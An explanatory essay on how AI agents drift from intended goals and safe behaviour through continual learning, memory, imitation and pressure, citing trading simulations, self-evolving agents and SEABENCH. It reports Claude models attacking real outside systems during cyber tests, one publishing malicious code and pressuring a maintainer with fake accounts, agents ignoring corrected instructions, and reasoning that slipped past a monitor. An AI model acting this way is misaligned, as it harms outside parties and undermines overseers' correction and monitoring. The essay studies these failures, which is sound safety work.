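Safety training has usually been the last step that changes a model before release, so developers could test the finished model in thousands of scenarios and expect the released version to behave in much the same way. But an agent that has spent six months learning at a company may have worked on projects, received instructions and reached conclusions that no tester has seen.

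Testers could write an artificial memory of the same size, but making it realistic is harder, because in a real memory one event leads to the next over months, and an agent's behaviour may depend on that history. Developers could instead test copies of the agent at intervals after release, though this takes much more work than testing one model once. If each customer's agent learns separately, developers can also infer less about the others from testing one.

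Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data, but an agent that keeps learning can acquire it later. A malicious user can also supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a whole dataset.

How serious this is depends on how the agent learns. If it can only add to a text file of limited size, people can read the file, search it for worrying changes or delete it. If learning can change the weights without limit, the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version that passed the tests, and nobody can simply see what has changed. The essay is therefore hopeful about limited, readable updates. Such updates would even let monitors see more than they do today, because a stored memory shows what an agent has retained as well as what it is currently doing.

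Text has its own drawback, since an agent can easily copy it. Competition may also push developers towards unlimited updates if those work much better or the hardest research problems require them.

### Can training make values hold?

Character training, which aims to give a model stable values and ways of behaving, is one possible safeguard. Developers could repeat some of it regularly while the agent is in use. Evidence suggests that the kind of training matters a lot. When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests, teaching it to behave well in them, the model misbehaved less in that test but did no better on measures the training hadn't targeted. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour even in situations very different from the training material.

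Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models about a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had learned about. This supports the second step of the argument, because the same training fitted more than one set of values. It also shows that developers can influence which set a model learns. Brown and Young's finding that early goals survive later training also suggests that developers can have this influence, although an early mistake could survive just as well.

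None of this shows that an agent's values would hold through months of learning under the pressures of a job. The studies compare models after training that developers planned, whereas an agent in use would learn from situations that no developer planned.

Developers could prevent changes of goal by freezing the system, but this would also preserve a wrong goal. The standard CoinRun agent was frozen when the researchers moved the coin, and it failed because pursuing its unchanged goal no longer earned the reward. People's wishes can also change so that a fixed goal no longer matches them, sometimes because of the agent itself. Continued learning would at least let developers correct such failures quickly, and one CoinRun agent did learn the right goal after the coin had moved.

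An agent that is corrected often may still fail when conditions next change. In a second experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and built a model that mostly refused any question dated after 2024. Training on questions from 2025 and 2026 taught it to answer questions from those years, but after each update it still refused every question from 2027. The researchers had given the model no character that would answer 2027 questions, so their setup partly determined the result. However, the questions were the same in every year, and training could have removed the refusals altogether. The researchers suggest leaving dates and similar clues out of real systems' prompts where possible, so that a model has less evidence of whether it is still in training.

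## Do language-model agents keep their goals and safe behaviour as conditions change?

A language-model agent can stop behaving as people intended for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a courier who used to collect a signature for every parcel starts leaving parcels on doorsteps. The courier may no longer care whether the parcels arrive (a changed goal) or may wrongly believe that the customers agreed to this (a changed belief). The courier may also be copying a previous courier, whose doorstep deliveries appear in the delivery log. Or a course in faster delivery may have weakened the courier's earlier training to ask for signatures.

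The theoretical arguments about later misalignment mostly concern goals. Experiments on language-model agents have so far found more evidence of the other three.

### A trading agent under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed a portfolio and traded once per simulated quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited only one goal, so the agent had to choose.

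The researchers then put pressure on the agent without telling it to change its goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read about more profitable competitors or receive emails from unhappy investors. Once it began to yield, it also saw news articles praising the fund's strategy. The most effective emails appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds, rather than making blunt demands.

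The main measure compares the agent's investments with and without pressure:

goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and the researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue its goal and completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the original drift was therefore probably not a lasting change of goal. An agent with a brief instruction may reasonably treat investors' emails as evidence of what the firm wants.

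A harder test used the same stronger prompt, but the agent had to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and switch to cutting them once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

| Model | Goal drift with the plain prompt and profit goal | After switching from profit to emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None in what it bought, over 240 runs; occasionally kept some old stocks |
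| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none in what it bought, but it increasingly failed to sell old stocks |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after only 16 quarters |

(The entry for Haiku is for runs without added pressure.)

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the agents' records of the profit phase. When they replaced the record with meaningless filler of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so a long context alone doesn't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. An agent that copies the random text can't operate its trading tools and gets the maximum drift score, so this test measures how readily an agent imitates its record, whatever it contains.

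The models most prone to this imitation also tended to drift most in the original test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, although they later name imitation as the main cause of drift. Imitation would also explain why the stronger prompt worked so well under pressure alone. An agent that starts by buying the right stocks can keep doing so by repeating itself, but it would be wrong to repeat its earlier actions after a long profit phase.

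Some evidence suggests that goals changed too. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what they were trying to achieve, GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have adopted the new goal or inferred a goal from its record. Either way, its weights had not changed, so the drift would not carry over into a new conversation.

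### Drift inherited from another agent

These four models are now old, and newer ones resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with five newer models, running two of them both with and without extended reasoning. All kept to the profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave each model the full record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. All the models continued the same drifting run, so a different run might have produced a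 different ranking.

In a version with a 32-quarter goal switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old agent's stocks. Keeping those stocks counts as drift because the score depends on the whole portfolio. If a model inherits 80 units of the wrong stocks and 20 of the right ones, then buys 20 more of the right ones, two thirds of the portfolio is still wrong.

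Unclear instructions caused some of this. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently from the drifting record only when the prompt specified that the available budget included stocks it already held. A model that continues a predecessor's work may not know how much of that work it should undo.

Following the record can also make an agent resist correction. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning also did well. An agent that ignores such a change has a stale goal, but a test that measures only departures from the original goal would score it as perfectly stable.

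How reliably a model followed its system prompt didn't predict how well it resisted inherited drift. When a user's message contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models that drifted most when given a bad record.

In a simulated emergency room, models had to put insured patients first while under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain the difference, but they ran each test only five times. The score also counts treating the sickest first as a failure, so low drift doesn't show that a model behaved well.

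The follow-up is stronger evidence of imitation than of changed goals, because several models could identify the correct goal but still failed to act on it. A company that replaces an old model with a better one partway through a job risks having the new model continue the old one's mistakes.

### Agents that change themselves

A self-evolving agent changes its own weights, memory, tools or workflow as it gains experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes agents less safe. In the table, a harmful result means the agent produced the requested harmful code.

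| What the agent changed | Effect on safety | After the researchers' mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through self-training | Fell in every model trained on its own data | Safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75% in one model |
| Memory, in a coding agent | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%; harmful results rose from 0.6% to 20.6% | 66.9% refusals, 13.1% harmful results |
| Memory, in service, sales, medicine and finance | Unsafe actions rose from zero to 71.8% on average | 51.4% |
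| Tools, written by the agent | Unsafe creation or use in 65.5% of cases | Not tested |
| Tools, found online with hidden malicious code | The best model refused only 7.3% | 69.0% refused by the same model |
| Workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%; harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1% | 13.1% refusals, 77.5% harmful results |

Self-training is the clearest case of weakened safety training. Models that trained on coding and planning tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Researchers checked two models every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. This loss of caution resembles catastrophic forgetting. A round of safety training afterwards restored little of that caution.

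Changes to an agent's memory don't alter the model's weights, so the original safety training remains in place. Yet the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points when it had only added lessons from earlier programming work to its context. Telling agents to treat their memories as references and decide for themselves reversed part of the drop, which suggests that they had been following their memories too closely.

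The service agents came closer to having a changed goal. The researchers gave them memories in which a shortcut had earned good results, and the agents often repeated it even when it went against the interests of the customer or the company. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. The agent was pursuing a substitute for good service, but the substitute was stored in its memory. Without any memory, all the models tested were safe in every case.

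The workflow result can be explained without any change in the model. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the workflow with the best coding results. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose one, tending to prefer the most detailed. A refusal contains little detail, so one compliant answer could beat two refusals. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals.

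The tool results are harder to interpret because the study doesn't compare the agents with ones that didn't evolve. The results show that agents often write insecure tools and accept malicious ones, but not that experience made them more likely to do so. Poor security judgement seems a better explanation than a change in goals or training.

### Harm from ordinary feedback

Several of these tests measured how agents responded to requests that were already harmful. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for harm that arises from ordinary work, without an attacker. Its agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records.

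Each sequence began with five tasks in which the agent received feedback and could update one of its operating instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then turned off updates and gave the agent five new tasks in which a recently learned habit might cause harm. Every task had a safe solution. For example, an assistant may learn to combine all available records when preparing for a medical appointment. If it does the same when an employer asks about the user's availability, it could reveal private health information.

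Across three models, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not evolved. They also had 316 safety failures in 720 tests, while the copies had none. That contrast is exaggerated because the researchers searched for tests in which the evolved agent failed and the copy stayed safe. A fairer comparison includes every version of a test that they tried during the search:

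| | Evolved agents | Copies that had not evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
| All versions tried | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

The difference of eight percentage points is still far too large to be due to chance. But the search revised tasks to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't estimate the difference in everyday use. Completing more tasks may also give an agent more chances to reveal something it shouldn't. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, judged all the results, including its own.

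Agents failed 55.8% of the selected tests after changes to tools and skills, compared with about 38% after the other two kinds of update. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, although it should have hidden them by default. Once a mistake like this is in the code, the agent repeats it every time it uses the tool.

A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools. The reasoning could look harmless in those cases because the fault was inside the tool.

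Das and colleagues therefore provide little evidence that the agents' goals changed or that the effects of their training weakened. The agents mostly followed rules they had added to their own context, but applied them too widely. Some failures also involved false beliefs. For example, an agent that had learned to give complete answers filled gaps in the records with guesses. Like stale skills, these rules had been right in other situations, and the agents needed to know where each rule applied.

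### When the simulation was real

An agent that hasn't changed can still do harm if it misjudges its environment. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Testers had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so the models had to work out for themselves that what they had been told was wrong.

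Each of the four models misjudged its situation differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated.
- An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It attacked several outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise gave it permission.
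- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task after breaking its practice target, but the command to quit didn't work. It then attacked outside systems that it took to be part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September, after a closer investigation, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

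The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in the results of only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

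Mythos 5's stated beliefs also depended on who would see them. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that researchers described as private. Inspection of the model's internal activity showed some signs of unstated doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

### Did the belief matter?

Anthropic tested whether a false belief had caused the attacks by replaying parts of the incidents with edited evidence, to see whether correcting the belief would stop them. When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real internet just before committing to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. A line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet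 stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behaviour more than evidence that the company was real did. The model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with that evidence added. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A direct message forbidding access reduced it to zero.

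Researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with the systems named in its task. The reminder quickly lost its effect as the model continued working:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. It resembles the trading agents' tendency to continue the pattern in their records, although those agents drifted to another goal and these models kept their original one. A rule stated once at the start of a long task may therefore be much less effective than the same rule repeated before each risky action. A working way to stop also helps. When researchers let the internal research model end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its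 practice target.

### The UK investigation

A separate incident began with a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. This time the testers had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

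In August the institute didn't yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later tested the model for the institute in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

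This fits Anthropic's replays, in which Mythos 5 did not act more cautiously when it had more doubt that it was in a simulation. Of the evidence the researchers added, only an unambiguous statement deterred it. The institute's copies of the test were simulated, so the model was right whenever it said that the people in them weren't real. Being right about this is a weaker excuse where the model itself predicted real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

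Together, the two investigations suggest that false beliefs explain only part of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents also don't show that safety training wore away during the work, since the model's weights stayed the same. The main failure was that concern for other people had too little influence on how the model pursued its task.

### Are newer models safer?

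XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

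XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Some evidence supports the training explanation. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test that the exercises didn't cover.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. But in Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful with real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also stated that an environment was simulated when it was real.

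Biased reasoning can mislead monitors as well. An Anthropic monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.
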